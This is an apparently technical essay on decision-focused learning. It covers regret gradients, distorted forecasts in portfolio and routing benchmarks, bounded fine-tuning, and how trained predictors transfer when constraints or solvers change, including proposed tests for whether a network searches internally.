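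Limited data can leave forecasts distorted even when the model class is flexible. A large network has zero training regret if each of its training forecasts lies in the cone that leads to the best decision. Many functions satisfy this, and the one the network learns depends on the starting weights, the step size and how the network interpolates between examples. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing some squared error into the loss to avoid strange-looking fits. The loss would then be lower for the more accurate of two predictors that lead to the same decisions.

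The constraints also mean that some forecast errors have no effect on regret. The grid that Lee and colleagues use has 25 junctions and 40 one-way roads. Suppose the forecasts are 3 too high on every road into a junction other than the start or destination, and 3 too low on every road out of it. The errors cancel on any route through that junction, and other routes don't change. At the start or destination, the same kind of error shifts every route by the same amount. The 25 junctions allow 24 independent errors of this kind, so only 16 of the forecast's 40 dimensions affect how routes compare. Squared error penalizes errors in all 40 dimensions, including the 24 that don't affect regret.

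### The regret gradient as a filtered prediction error

Lee and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies which errors the loss ignores and how strongly it responds to the rest. The theorem covers solvers that minimize

$$\phi(z) + \hat c^\top z$$

over decisions $z$ that satisfy linear equalities and inequalities, where $\phi$ is a known convex function, such as the risk of a portfolio. Regret now includes $\phi$ as well as the linear cost. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$ at the solver's answer, which measures how sharply the objective curves. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the binding constraints, meaning the equalities and any inequalities that hold exactly at that answer. The theorem makes three assumptions:

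- $H$ is positive definite, so the objective curves upwards in every direction.
- The rows of $J$ are linearly independent, so no binding constraint repeats what the others already require.
- Each binding inequality has a strictly positive multiplier, which means that relaxing it slightly would improve the solver's objective.

Under these assumptions, a small enough change in the forecast leaves the same constraints binding. If $e = \hat c - c$ is the prediction error, the gradient of regret with respect to the forecast is

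$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{regret} = P_H\,e, \qquad P_H = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top\bigl(JH^{-1}J^\top\bigr)^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by $P_H$ first scales the error by the inverse of the curvature, then projects the result onto the feasible directions, those in which the decision can move without leaving a binding constraint. The gradient of half the squared error is $e$, so the regret gradient is the accuracy gradient after this scaling and projection.

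In the proof, a small change $\delta$ in the forecast changes the solver's decision by $-P_H\delta$, so the gradient of regret is $-P_H$ times the slope of the true objective at the chosen decision. Because the decision is optimal for the forecast, this slope equals $-e$ plus a combination of the binding constraints' rows. $P_H$ maps every such combination to zero, so the gradient is $P_H e$.

Take two variables that must sum to 1, with $\phi(z) = \tfrac12(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$, so that $H = I$. Let the variables be shares of a portfolio that allows short sales, so they can be negative. The only constraint gives $J = (1\;\;1)$, and

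$$P_H = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the true costs are (1, 1) and the forecast is (4, 2), so the error is (3, 1). The regret gradient is

$$\tfrac12\,(3-1,\; 1-3) = (1, -1).$$

The solver picks $(-0.5, 1.5)$, while the best decision is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Their true objective values are 2.25 and 1.25, so regret is 1.

The error (3, 1) is the sum of a shared error (2, 2) and a difference (1, −1). The shared error accounts for 8 of the 10 units of squared error, but only the difference affects the gradient. If the forecast could move freely, one gradient step of size 1 would take it from (4, 2) to (3, 3). There the solver would pick the best decision, and both the regret and its gradient would be zero, so training would stop with both forecast costs still 2 too high. The same step on half the squared error would reach the true costs, (1, 1).

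Curvature affects how strongly the loss responds. If the second variable's curvature were 4 instead of 1, the error (3, 1) would give a gradient of (0.4, −0.4), because the decision would move less for the same change in forecast.

A decision can be bad even when the gradient is zero. If the portfolio forbids short sales, the forecast (4, 2) leads the solver to (0, 1), and regret is 0.25. Two constraints bind in a two-dimensional problem, so no feasible direction is left, and the gradient is zero although all three assumptions hold. The theorem applies while the same constraints bind, and an error that doesn't affect the gradient under one set of constraints can matter under another.

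Routing problems don't satisfy the first assumption, because their objective is linear and has no curvature. For these, Lee and colleagues add a small quadratic term during training, and the theorem describes that smoothed version. The gradient can still be weak, so PEAR adds back a little of the error component that the projection removes. This gives its predictors a weak accuracy signal in directions that regret alone would ignore. With the smoothing fixed, adding back the default amount reduced knapsack regret at degree 8 from 0.477% to 0.437%, but five times that amount raised it to 0.653%. On the shortest-path task, adding the error back made little difference.

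Without that addition, the theorem implies that the gradient for a linear predictor on the grid lies, on every trip, within the 16 dimensions that affect how routes compare. Under plain gradient descent, the predictor's weights would never move in the other 24, and its forecasts there would depend only on its initialization. The resulting errors would be ones that training never corrected, though an observer might mistake them for deliberate distortion. Optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately, including the one used in these experiments, can move the weights in those 24 dimensions, but not because doing so reduces regret.

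### The function and the algorithm

These results concern the function a predictor computes, meaning the forecast it gives for each input. Low regret shows that the forecast leads the solver to a good decision on typical inputs. It gives little evidence about the forecast's size or common level, or about comparisons that never affected a decision. Noisy data, a surrogate loss or some added squared error can constrain these further, so how much remains undetermined depends on the training setup as well as on regret.

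These losses depend only on a network's outputs, so they don't determine which algorithm it uses to compute them. Suppose the weather is either dry or wet and traffic is either light or heavy, giving four possible inputs. One network stores the best route for each input and outputs $\mathbf 1 - 2v$. Another estimates the cost of every road, adds up the costs of each route, picks the cheapest and also outputs $\mathbf 1 - 2v$. Only the second is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. If the two networks agree on all four inputs, they have the same regret, SPO+ loss and squared error, whatever the true costs are. A third network could run the same search as the second but output its accurate cost estimates. So neither accurate nor distorted forecasts show whether a network runs a search.

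The tangent-space theorem doesn't change this, because its gradient is with respect to the forecast. To update the weights, the training program multiplies that gradient by each weight's effect on the forecast, and those effects depend on the network's internals. Training could well favour one of these algorithms, perhaps because gradient descent reaches it more easily from a random start. Showing that would take evidence about the architecture and the course of training, since the loss is the same for both.

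Training may rarely produce the pure code. A network that outputs $\mathbf 1 - 2v$ for a knapsack of 100 items has to work out which items to pack, which can be a hard combinatorial problem. If it outputs expected values instead, it only has to learn how values depend on the features, and the solver chooses the items. When the decision problem is hard, forecasts that carry information about costs are therefore probably easier to learn than the decisions themselves. This argument is much weaker when a few decisions are best on nearly every input, because a small classifier can then choose among them without comparing their costs.

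## How decision-focused training changes the forecasts

The decision loss permits both accurate and heavily distorted forecasts, so we have to examine trained predictors to find out which kind they produce. Lee, Jeon, Bae and Lee (2025), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, did this for stock portfolios. Their downstream optimizer chooses the portfolio weights $w$ that maximize

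$$w^\top\hat\mu - \lambda\,w^\top\Sigma w,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the vector of forecast returns and $\lambda$ sets how much the investor dislikes risk. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each stock's returns vary and how they move together. The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative.

The data were daily returns from 2010 to 2024 for the stocks in two American indices, the Dow 30 and the S&P 100. A four-layer network received the last 60 days of returns for every stock and forecast the next day's returns. The covariance matrix came from the same 60 days. The training loss was a mixture,

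$$\alpha\cdot\text{regret} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{squared error},$$

with five values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, four values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5, and five random seeds for each combination.

### Concentrated portfolios and polarized forecasts

If no stock may exceed one fifth of the portfolio, the solver has to hold at least five stocks. With accuracy-trained predictors, it held 6.1 on average at the lowest risk aversion and 7.5 at the highest. With predictors trained only on regret, it held 5.0 at every level of risk aversion and with every seed. Five weights of at most one fifth can add up to 1 only if all five are at the cap, so the solver was putting the maximum into five stocks and nothing into the others. With the same predictors, it held 10.0 stocks when the cap was one tenth and a single stock when there was no cap.

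As $\alpha$ rose, squared error rose and regret on test data fell. The forecasts also became too high for stocks in the portfolio and too low for the rest. At $\alpha = 1$, forecasts for the three stocks with the largest average weights were 0.5 to 1.5 too high throughout the test period, and forecasts for the three with the smallest weights were too low by similar amounts. Under accuracy training, the errors for both groups fluctuated around zero. The portfolio study doesn't give units for these errors, but even in percentage points they would be large for a daily return.

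Any noisy predictor would produce part of this pattern. The solver tends to pick stocks with high forecasts, so it is more likely to pick a stock whose forecast is too high by chance. The gap between included and excluded stocks therefore widens when the forecasts become more spread out for any reason. The persistent errors on particular stocks are harder to explain this way, because chance errors should not keep the same sign for a whole test period.

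The effect on investment returns is less clear than the effect on the forecasts. An intermediate $\alpha$ gave the highest annual return in six of the eight combinations of index and risk aversion. On the Dow 30 with $\lambda = 1$, for example, the return was 11.5% for accuracy training, 32.7% for an even mixture and 18.0% for regret alone. However, 5 of the 32 models with some regret in the loss had lower returns than accuracy training, although the study describes such models as consistently better. On the S&P 100 with $\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, $\alpha = 0.75$ returned 9.1%, compared with 20.9% for accuracy training and 29.2% for regret alone. The table of returns gives no spread across seeds, and results this uneven are weak evidence for any particular mixture.

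### Whether the covariance matrix explains the bias

Lee, Jeon, Bae and Lee explain the biases using a simplified problem with no constraints on the weights. The best portfolio is then $\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu/(2\lambda)$. If the true returns are $\mu$, the portfolio's true objective value improves fastest when the forecast moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\hat\mu).$$

With squared error, the direction would be $\mu-\hat\mu$, so each stock's forecast would respond only to its own error. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ "tilts" the errors, so an error on one stock also moves the forecasts for correlated stocks. The study's hypothesis is that this tilting leads to the biased forecasts and concentrated portfolios.

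The formula is correct, but it doesn't imply any bias. Averaged over all days with the same features $x$, the direction becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb E[\mu\mid x]-\hat\mu\bigr).$$

Because $\Sigma$ is invertible, this is zero only when the forecast equals the conditional mean. The tilt affects how training approaches that point but does not move it. If a predictor is flexible enough to output the conditional mean, the tilt alone gives no reason to expect it to end up anywhere else.

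Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Integrating prediction in mean-variance portfolio optimization*, reach a compatible result for linear predictors. They solve for the regression coefficients that minimize the decision cost, and prove that these are unbiased if returns are linear in the features and the solver uses the correct covariance matrix. The proof covers portfolios with no constraints or only equality constraints, such as weights that sum to 1. If the covariance matrix is wrong, the coefficients are biased.

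A single asset illustrates why. Suppose its expected return is $m$ and its variance is $v$, but the solver uses $\hat v$. The forecast that leads to the best investment is

$$\hat\mu = m\,\frac{\hat v}{v}.$$

If the solver uses a variance that is half the true value, it will invest twice as much as it should for any given forecast. Halving the forecast makes the investment exactly right, even though the forecast of the return is then wrong.

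Butler and Kwon simulated ten assets whose returns were linear in the features. When they estimated the covariance matrix from 200 observations, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same results. With 100 or 50 observations, decision-focused training mostly produced better portfolios, despite less accurate forecasts. The bias is useful in this setting because it compensates for errors in the estimated matrix. That can't explain the biases in the portfolio study, which used the same estimated matrix in the solver and in the regret calculation, so training never penalized errors in the matrix.

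### What weight limits and limited capacity add

The real portfolios did have limits on their weights, and these change the gradient. Take two uncorrelated stocks with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let $d$ be the forecast return of the first minus that of the second. The solver puts a share

$$w = \tfrac12 + \frac{d}{4\lambda\sigma^2}$$

into the first stock, until the share reaches 0 or 1. Once $d$ is larger than $2\lambda\sigma^2$ in either direction, all the money is in one stock and a small change in the forecasts has no effect. Inside that range, the average regret gradient pulls $d$ towards the true expected difference. Outside it, the gradient is zero, as the tangent-space theorem also implies when no feasible direction is left.

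The range is narrow for daily returns. If each stock's return typically varies by 1% a day and $\lambda = 1$, its edge is at a difference of 0.02 percentage points. Suppose the true expected difference is 0.01 points, for which the best share is 75%. On a typical day, the two actual returns differ by about one point. Training compares the forecasts with these noisy returns, so a single step can easily push $d$ far past the edge. The solver then puts 100% into one stock, and regret provides no gradient to bring the forecast back, although 75% would be better on average.

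A cap on each weight has a similar effect. With a cap of $1/k$, the portfolio stops responding to small changes in the forecasts once the weakest stock it holds is forecast to return at least $2\lambda\sigma^2/k$ more than the strongest stock it leaves out. At $\lambda = 5$ with a cap of one fifth, that gap is 0.02 percentage points a day, or about 5% a year. Accurate forecasts would probably not keep the fifth- and sixth-ranked stocks that far apart every day. These numbers are rough because real stocks are correlated. Still, holding exactly five stocks at the highest risk aversion looks more like the result of training stuck in a flat region than the best available strategy.

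This would also explain why the forecasts were most extreme at $\alpha = 1$. Squared error has a gradient wherever the forecast is wrong, so even a small share of it in the loss pulls forecasts back from the flat regions. The study didn't test this explanation.

When a predictor has limited capacity, the covariance tilt can by itself change the forecasts. Suppose a predictor must give one shared forecast for two uncorrelated stocks, with expected returns of 4 and 1 and variances of 1 and 4. Training on squared error gives 2.5, the plain average. If the portfolio is unconstrained, training on regret weights each stock by the inverse of its variance and gives 3.4, because the solver takes larger positions in the safer stock and errors there add more regret. The shared forecast is then 0.6 too low for the safer stock and 2.4 too high for the riskier one.

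So the tilt can bias a predictor that is too simple. In this example, however, the solver holds more of the stock whose return is underestimated, the opposite of the pattern in the portfolio study. Limited data may matter more in that study. The Dow 30 network had 1,800 inputs but only about 3,800 trading days in fifteen years of data, so it could have fitted chance differences between stocks.

### How much accuracy the methods give up

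Methods that reach similar regret can lose very different amounts of accuracy. In their tangent-space paper, Lee and colleagues measured regret and accuracy on the shortest-path and knapsack benchmarks. The table gives their results at degree 2, where a linear predictor is nearly adequate. PFYL adds random noise to the forecasts to smooth the loss, DBB estimates a gradient by perturbing the solver's input, and LAVA compares the best decision with neighbouring ones that it computes in advance.

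| Training method | Shortest path: squared error | Shortest path: regret | Knapsack: squared error | Knapsack: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.00 | 0.135% | 0.18 | 0.35% |
| SPO+ | 0.31 | 0.120% | 4.59 | 0.29% |
| PFYL | 1.78 | 0.177% | 8.97 | 0.51% |
| DBB | 0.10 | 0.509% | 12.07 | 1.85% |
| LAVA | 1.16 | 0.104% | 10.97 | 0.44% |
| PEAR | 0.01 | 0.104% | 2.54 | 0.29% |

On the shortest-path task, LAVA and PEAR had the same regret, but LAVA's squared error was roughly a hundred times larger, so almost none of its extra error can have been necessary for its decisions. PFYL and DBB had higher error and higher regret than the predictor trained for accuracy on both tasks, so distorting the forecasts does not guarantee better decisions. Some of the error may be only a harmless change of scale. Rescaling each predictor's forecasts to fit the true costs before measuring the error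 would show how much.

At degree 8, where the linear predictor fits badly, the trade-off between regret and accuracy looks better. On the shortest-path task, SPO+ greatly reduced regret but raised squared error from 4.59 to 6.24. On the knapsack task, it cut regret by two thirds, from 2.29% to 0.76%, while squared error rose only from 139.4 to 141.3, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Decisions can therefore improve a lot with little loss of accuracy.

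In the same paper's portfolio task on S&P 100 stocks, normalized squared error was 1.11 for accuracy training and between 1.46 and 1.49 for three decision-focused methods. The decision-focused methods reduced regret from 90.8% to between 85.4% and 87.9%, but their regret varied by about 7 points across runs.

### Limiting the distortion

If much of the distortion is unnecessary, engineers should be able to limit it and still get the better decisions. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduce decision-focused fine-tuning, which keeps an existing predictor fixed and trains a second network to multiply each of its forecasts by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The existing predictor can be a decision tree model or a simulation, because training needs no gradient through it.

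The correction provably raises the root mean squared error by no more than $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the original forecasts. This guarantee is relative to the original predictor, so any errors that predictor already had may remain.

The limit also restricts which decisions can change. Suppose the original forecasts for routes A and B are 10 and 12. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, A's forecast can't rise above 10.5 and B's can't fall below 11.4, so the solver will always choose A. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the value used in the synthetic experiments, the correction can reverse the choice whenever the larger forecast is less than three times the smaller. Even then, it can't change 10 and 12 into a pair such as 1 and 100.

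Yang and colleagues tried the method on a problem from DiDi, a ride-hailing company that divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The forecasts estimate how effective subsidies will be in each city:

| Method | Regret | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained tree model | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Tree model with bounded correction | 2.39% | 0.49 |

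The true values formed two clusters. The SPO+ network's forecasts merged them into one, while the corrected forecasts kept both. The bounded correction matched the network's regret with about a quarter of its squared error. One method used trees and the other a neural network, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that good decisions here didn't require merging the clusters. Correcting a simulation model instead reduced regret from 2.79% to 2.11% with almost no change in squared error. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.2 reduced regret little further, but squared error kept growing.

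The gains on the synthetic tasks were very small. For example, regret on one network-flow dataset fell from 4.49% to 4.39%. A tight limit may also rule out useful corrections when the original predictor is poor.

A mixed loss like the one in the portfolio study restricts forecasts less tightly than the bounded correction, which limits each forecast separately. It penalizes average error, so a few forecasts can still move a long way. Yang and colleagues describe the mixed loss as a special case of their constrained problem, with a penalty on squared error in place of a fixed limit.

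### Whether the biases are features

The portfolio study concludes that the biases in its forecasts are "features, not flaws". Its main evidence is that bias increased and test regret fell as $\alpha$ rose. But training could have improved the ranking of the stocks while also exaggerating the gaps between them, and the better ranking alone might have reduced regret. Researchers could test this by shrinking the gaps without changing the ranking, then running the solver again. If the exaggeration is useful, regret should rise.

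The claim is right for some biases. Butler and Kwon's biased coefficients correct for a faulty covariance matrix, and distortion can also help a predictor that is too simple for its data. The results for LAVA and DiDi suggest that much of the distortion in other cases is a by-product of the training method. Forecasts that are always far too high for the same few stocks have the same effect as a rule to hold those stocks every day, which requires no forecasting or search. A comparison with a fixed portfolio of the most heavily weighted stocks would therefore help in the portfolio study.

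Measurements like these can show whether a predictor's forecasts are distorted, but not whether the predictor searches internally. The portfolio network had the information for a search, since its inputs were the same 60 days of returns that determined the covariance matrix. A researcher could shuffle the order of days separately for each stock, which would change the correlations between stocks but not any stock's average return or variance. The resulting forecasts could then be compared with those from a shuffle that used the same order for every stock and so preserved the correlations. If the forecasts responded to the order of days but not to the correlations, even at high risk aversion, that would be evidence against an internal search over portfolios. A response to the correlations would be harder to interpret, because a network can learn to react to them without comparing any portfolios.

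## What happens when the optimizer or its constraints change

Measurements on the training problem show the size of a predictor's forecast errors, but not how much those errors will matter when the same forecasts are used for a different decision. To find out, researchers can keep the trained predictor fixed, change which decisions the solver may choose, and measure regret again. Lee and colleagues did this in their tangent-space paper with a new trip across the grid, a knapsack with a different capacity, and a portfolio that allows short sales. The same process generated the true costs each time, so a predictor that had learned the costs correctly would not need to learn anything new.

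### A new trip across the same grid

The routing predictors were linear and used five features to make forecasts for 40 roads. Lee and colleagues trained them on 1,000 cases in which the trip ran from the top-left corner of the grid to the bottom-right, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They then tested the predictors on trips between the other two corners, with the direction of the vertical roads reversed.

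The paper's main text describes this as swapping the start and the destination. Simply reversing the trip would not have tested anything, because every route would use the same roads at the same total cost. The appendix gives the new trip as bottom-left to top-right in one place and the reverse in another, which makes no difference for the same reason.

The table gives regret as a percentage of the optimal cost at degree 8, where a linear predictor fits the true costs badly.

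| Training method | Original trip | New trip |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| PFYL | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| DBB | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| LAVA | 6.2% | 123.4% |
| PEAR | 4.2% | 21.4% |

Regret for SPO+ rose about tenfold, while regret for the accuracy-trained predictor hardly changed. LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best ones. Results for the decision-focused methods varied between seeds, by about 10 points for SPO+ and 9 for PEAR, but the 29-point gap between SPO+ and squared error is much larger.

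The results at degree 2 are more informative because a linear predictor is nearly adequate there and can be accurate in one place without losing much accuracy in another. SPO+ and squared error had almost the same regret on the original trip, but on the new one squared error stayed at 0.14% and SPO+ rose to 9.38%. LAVA and PEAR had tied on the original trip, but on the new one LAVA's regret was 16.84% and PEAR's was 0.32%. So regret under the training constraints did not indicate which predictors would fail when the trip changed.

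### Whether the predictors memorized routes

Lee and colleagues take these failures as a sign that the existing methods memorize optimal paths. This can't be literally true, because each predictor had at most 240 parameters, and the SPO+ predictor had an average regret of 4.4% when choosing among 70 possible routes on 500 cases it had not trained on. The SPO+ predictor must have learned something general about how the best route depends on the features.

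The claim is more plausible if it means that the predictor is an implicit policy for one trip. But the failures don't establish this either, because a predictor can forecast the cost of every route on the original trip exactly and still fail on the new one.

For example, suppose the true costs of a single square block's sides are 4 for the top, 3 for the right, 2 for the left and 6 for the bottom. The predictor gets the top and right correct, but forecasts 5 for the left and 3 for the bottom.

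On the original trip, from top-left to bottom-right, the van can take the top and right sides at a cost of 7 or the left and bottom sides at a cost of 8, and the forecasts for both routes are correct. From bottom-left to top-right, it can take the left and top sides at a cost of 6 or the bottom and right sides at a cost of 9. The forecasts for these routes are reversed, so the solver chooses the more expensive one, and the regret is 3, half the cost of the best route. The errors in the left and bottom forecasts cancelled on the original trip because any route that used one of those sides also used the other, but each route on the new trip uses only one of them.

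The same thing happens on the full grid, assuming each forecast stays attached to the same stretch of road. The errors that make no difference to the original trip form a 24-dimensional space, but only an 8-dimensional part of it also makes no difference to the new trip. That part consists of equal shifts to all the horizontal roads between two neighbouring columns, or to all the vertical roads between two neighbouring rows. These shifts make no difference because every route on either trip uses exactly one road from each such group. The other 16 dimensions contain errors that training on regret did not penalize but that matter on the new trip.

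This may also explain why PEAR, which adds back some of the error that the regret gradient filters out, did better than the other decision-focused methods. Lee and colleagues varied the size of this addition only on the original trip. Repeating the new-trip test without the addition would show whether it accounts for PEAR's advantage.

Accuracy predicted transfer well across the six methods in this task. At degree 8, ranking them by squared error gives almost the same order as ranking them by regret on the new trip. Only PFYL and DBB change places, and their errors are nearly equal.

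Researchers could distinguish an implicit policy from an incomplete cost model by comparing the forecast and true total costs of all 70 original routes. An incomplete cost model would rank most of them correctly, including the bad ones, whereas an implicit policy would only have to make the best route stand out. This test would work best at degree 2, because at degree 8 even the accuracy-trained predictor has large errors.

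### Knapsacks and short sales

The knapsack results partly go the other way. Lee and colleagues trained predictors on a knapsack that could hold half the total weight of 100 items, then changed the capacity. These are the regrets at degree 8:

| Training method | Capacity 0.3 | Capacity 0.5 (training) | Capacity 0.7 | Capacity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.25% | 2.29% | 2.04% | 2.73% |
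| SPO+ | 1.98% | 0.76% | 1.19% | 3.07% |
| PFYL | 2.66% | 1.06% | 1.26% | 3.31% |
| DBB | 2.16% | 1.08% | 1.85% | 4.26% |
| LAVA | 7.20% | 1.35% | 1.54% | 5.40% |
| PEAR | 1.63% | 0.44% | 0.55% | 1.23% |

SPO+ kept its advantage over squared error at capacities of 0.3 and 0.7, and lost it only at 0.9, the furthest from the capacity used in training. The pattern was similar at degree 2, where SPO+ was better at 0.3, about equal at 0.7, and had three times the regret of squared error at 0.9.

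Lee and colleagues suggest that packing a knapsack depends on how items rank, not on their exact values, and that decision-focused training captures the ranking. The structure of the problem supports this, because if items can be split, the best packing takes them in order of value per unit of weight until the knapsack is full. A different capacity moves the cut-off but doesn't change the order. An error that adds the same value per unit of weight to every item is harmless at any capacity, provided the forecasts stay positive, and no other independent error is harmless across all possible packings. So, unlike the new trip, a new capacity doesn't make a whole class of previously harmless errors matter. But it does move the cut-off to items that were seldom near it during training, and a capacity of 0.9 moves it furthest. This may explain why every decision-focused method had its highest regret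 relative to squared error at that capacity.

PEAR had lower regret than squared error at every capacity at degree 8, although its squared error was about a third higher. Its distortions therefore carried over to new constraints and were probably useful there. A linear predictor can't match steeply nonlinear values everywhere, and PEAR's errors seem to have fallen where they did less damage to the ranking. The paper says PEAR was best at every capacity and degree, but at a capacity of 0.3, SPO+ had slightly lower regret at degrees 2 and 4.

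In the portfolio test, Lee and colleagues trained the predictors with a solver that could not short stocks, then allowed short positions of up to 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the portfolio's value in each stock. With the 10% limit, regret was 119.9% for accuracy training, 124.1% for PEAR and between 129% and 130% for two other decision-focused methods. With the 100% limit, it was 138.3% for accuracy training, 153.4% for PEAR, and 162.4% and 167.6% for the other two. Accuracy training had been the worst of the four under the original constraints, though by less than the variation between runs.

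All four did badly, since regret above 100% means the shortfall was larger than the value of the best portfolio. The order still makes sense. When short sales are forbidden, a stock forecast to do poorly and one forecast to do terribly both get a weight of zero, so training on regret does little to teach the predictor to distinguish them. When short sales are allowed, that difference determines how much of each stock the solver sells short.

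### What three kinds of predictor would do

None of these tests could have revealed an internal optimizer, because the features contained no information about the trip, the capacity or the short-selling rule. The routing and knapsack predictors were also linear, so they could not have performed a search.

Three predictors illustrate what a better test could show: an accurate cost model, an implicit policy, and an internal optimizer that finds the best decision and encodes it in its forecasts. If routes A and B have true costs of 10 and 12, the accurate model outputs (10, 12), while the other two might both output (1, 100).

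*Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily training produces forecasts of the second kind. In its example, agents A and B have true disutilities of 0 and 1, and the solver picks the agent with the lower forecast. If training minimizes A's forecast minus B's, gradient descent pushes A's forecast down and B's up without limit. The solver always makes the right choice, but if A became unavailable, B's inflated forecast would mislead it, as in the closed-route example.

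The table sets out how each kind of predictor should respond to a change after training.

| Change | Accurate cost model | Implicit policy | Internal optimizer that encodes its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constraints, absent from the predictor's inputs | Good decisions | Bad decisions when they depend on untested comparisons | Bad decisions, for the same reason |
| New constraints, included in the inputs | Good decisions, same forecasts | Good decisions only near constraints that it trained on | Good decisions, with forecasts that change to suit the constraints |
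| Different exact solver, same problem | No change | No change | No change |
| Less exact solver, same problem | Some errors between close options | Fewer errors if the margins are wide | Fewer errors if the margins are wide |

The second row is the informative one. To test it, the delivery company could train a deep network whose inputs include the list of open roads. It would close different roads at random during training and hold out some combinations of closures for the final test. An accurate model's forecast for B should be the same whether A is open or closed, unless drivers from A crowd onto B. The company could rule out that complication by leaving A open but giving the network a list that marks it as closed. If the forecast for B then falls sharply, the network isn't just estimating the cost of B.

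Good decisions on the withheld combinations would still be weaker evidence of search than they seem, because many of those combinations would resemble ones from training, and a network can learn a rule such as "if A is closed, lower the forecast for B" without comparing any routes. It is harder to pass the test with such rules when the best detour depends on several closures together. The test would also fail to detect an internal optimizer that reported accurate costs, because its outputs would match those of the accurate model.

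### New problems with the same structure

Some research on decision-focused learning seems to contradict the routing result. *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) reports that decision-focused training generalizes better to unseen problems than accuracy training does. The problems are Markov decision processes, in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the situation that follows. The predictor estimates the missing parts of the problem, and then a reinforcement learning program or a standard planning algorithm finds a policy.

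In one domain, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid in which about a fifth of the intermediate cells are cliffs with large penalties. In another, a ranger looks for snares at 20 sites. In the third, a health worker chooses which of five tuberculosis patients to support each day. Each experiment used seven problems for training, one for validation and two for testing, and Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs. They tried both random and near-optimal recorded behaviour as training data.

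The two variants with the better gradient approximation scored higher than accuracy training in all six comparisons. In the snare problem with near-optimal data, they scored 4.8 and 4.3, compared with 3.7 for accuracy training. Some of the other gains were smaller than the reported uncertainty. Variants with a cruder approximation sometimes did worse than accuracy training. In the snare problem with random data, for example, one scored −0.1, compared with 0.8 for accuracy training.

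These results are compatible with the routing failures. The test problems had new rewards or transition probabilities but the same structure and kind of task, so they are more like the 500 fresh cases on the original trip than like the new trip. The training loss also included some prediction error, which discourages extreme forecasts.

The grid predictors also had less freedom to distort their forecasts than the routing predictor did. In the grid domain, the same predictor forecasts every cell's reward from that cell's features, so it can't mark out a particular path if the features don't reveal the cell's position. The routing predictor had separate weights for each of the 40 roads, so training could raise the forecast for one road and lower the forecast for its neighbour in every case. Shah and colleagues say that predictors in this field typically forecast each item separately from its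 own features, so the routing benchmark may overstate how badly other decision-focused predictors would transfer. A shared predictor can still exaggerate, for instance by making every cliff look far worse than it is.

Training on several tasks at once limits the distortion more directly. Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, used one set of forecast costs for several shortest-path and travelling salesperson problems (finding the lowest-cost tour through a set of places) on the same graph of 30 locations. The training loss was the sum of the tasks' decision losses, so a distortion that helped one task could raise the loss on another. In the one-block example, training on both trips would penalize the errors on the left and bottom sides, because they lead to a bad decision on the new trip.

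With 100 training cases, predictors trained on all the tasks together made better decisions than predictors trained on one task at a time. Adding squared error to the loss consistently helped the methods that learned from observed costs. Training only for accuracy gave more accurate forecasts but much higher regret. With 1,000 cases, the advantage of training on several tasks disappeared.

Tang and Khalil tested their predictors on the tasks they had trained for, so the results don't show how well the forecasts would work for a new destination. If untested comparisons are the main problem, regret on a withheld task should fall as the number and variety of training tasks grow, even when regret on the training tasks no longer improves. If it didn't fall, that would be evidence against this explanation.

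### Replacing the solver

Changing the solver is a different test from changing the constraints. Given the same forecasts, two exact solvers return the same decision whenever a single decision is best. If the company replaces its routing program with another exact one, neither bent nor accurate forecasts will perform worse, except when routes tie.

With an inexact solver, distorted forecasts can lead to better decisions than accurate ones. Suppose a fast routing program guarantees only that the predicted cost of its route is within 25% of the lowest. Given the accurate forecast (10, 12) for routes A and B, it might return B, because 12 is within 25% of 10. Given the distorted forecast (1, 100), it has to return A. Exaggerating the gap between the routes protects the decision from errors in the solver. A predictor that does this could therefore transfer very well to a new solver but very badly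 to a new set of routes.

Many decision-focused methods already use slightly different solvers in training and testing. In the knapsack experiments, PEAR and LAVA trained with a solver that could pack fractions of items, but Lee and colleagues tested them with one that could pack only whole items. PEAR still had the lowest regret of any method when the knapsack's capacity was the same as in training. LAVA did worse than SPO+, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the change of solver may not be the reason.

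Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, 2026) change the solving step more substantially. During training, their method replaces the planning problem's constraints with a smaller number of random combinations of them, solves several of these simplified problems, and averages the answers. In use, it solves the full predicted problem. They report lower regret than with either accuracy training or an earlier decision-focused method. The forecasts therefore work with a different solver from the one used in training. However, the method was designed for that particular change, and the simplification may itself have encouraged forecasts that tolerate it.

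In these planning problems, the forecasts also determine which plans the solver can choose from. If training scored each plan only by its true rewards, it could favour false forecasts that let the solver choose an impossible plan. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for plans that violate the true constraints, and prove that the true parameters then minimize the training loss. The proof does not extend to the averaged simplified problems.

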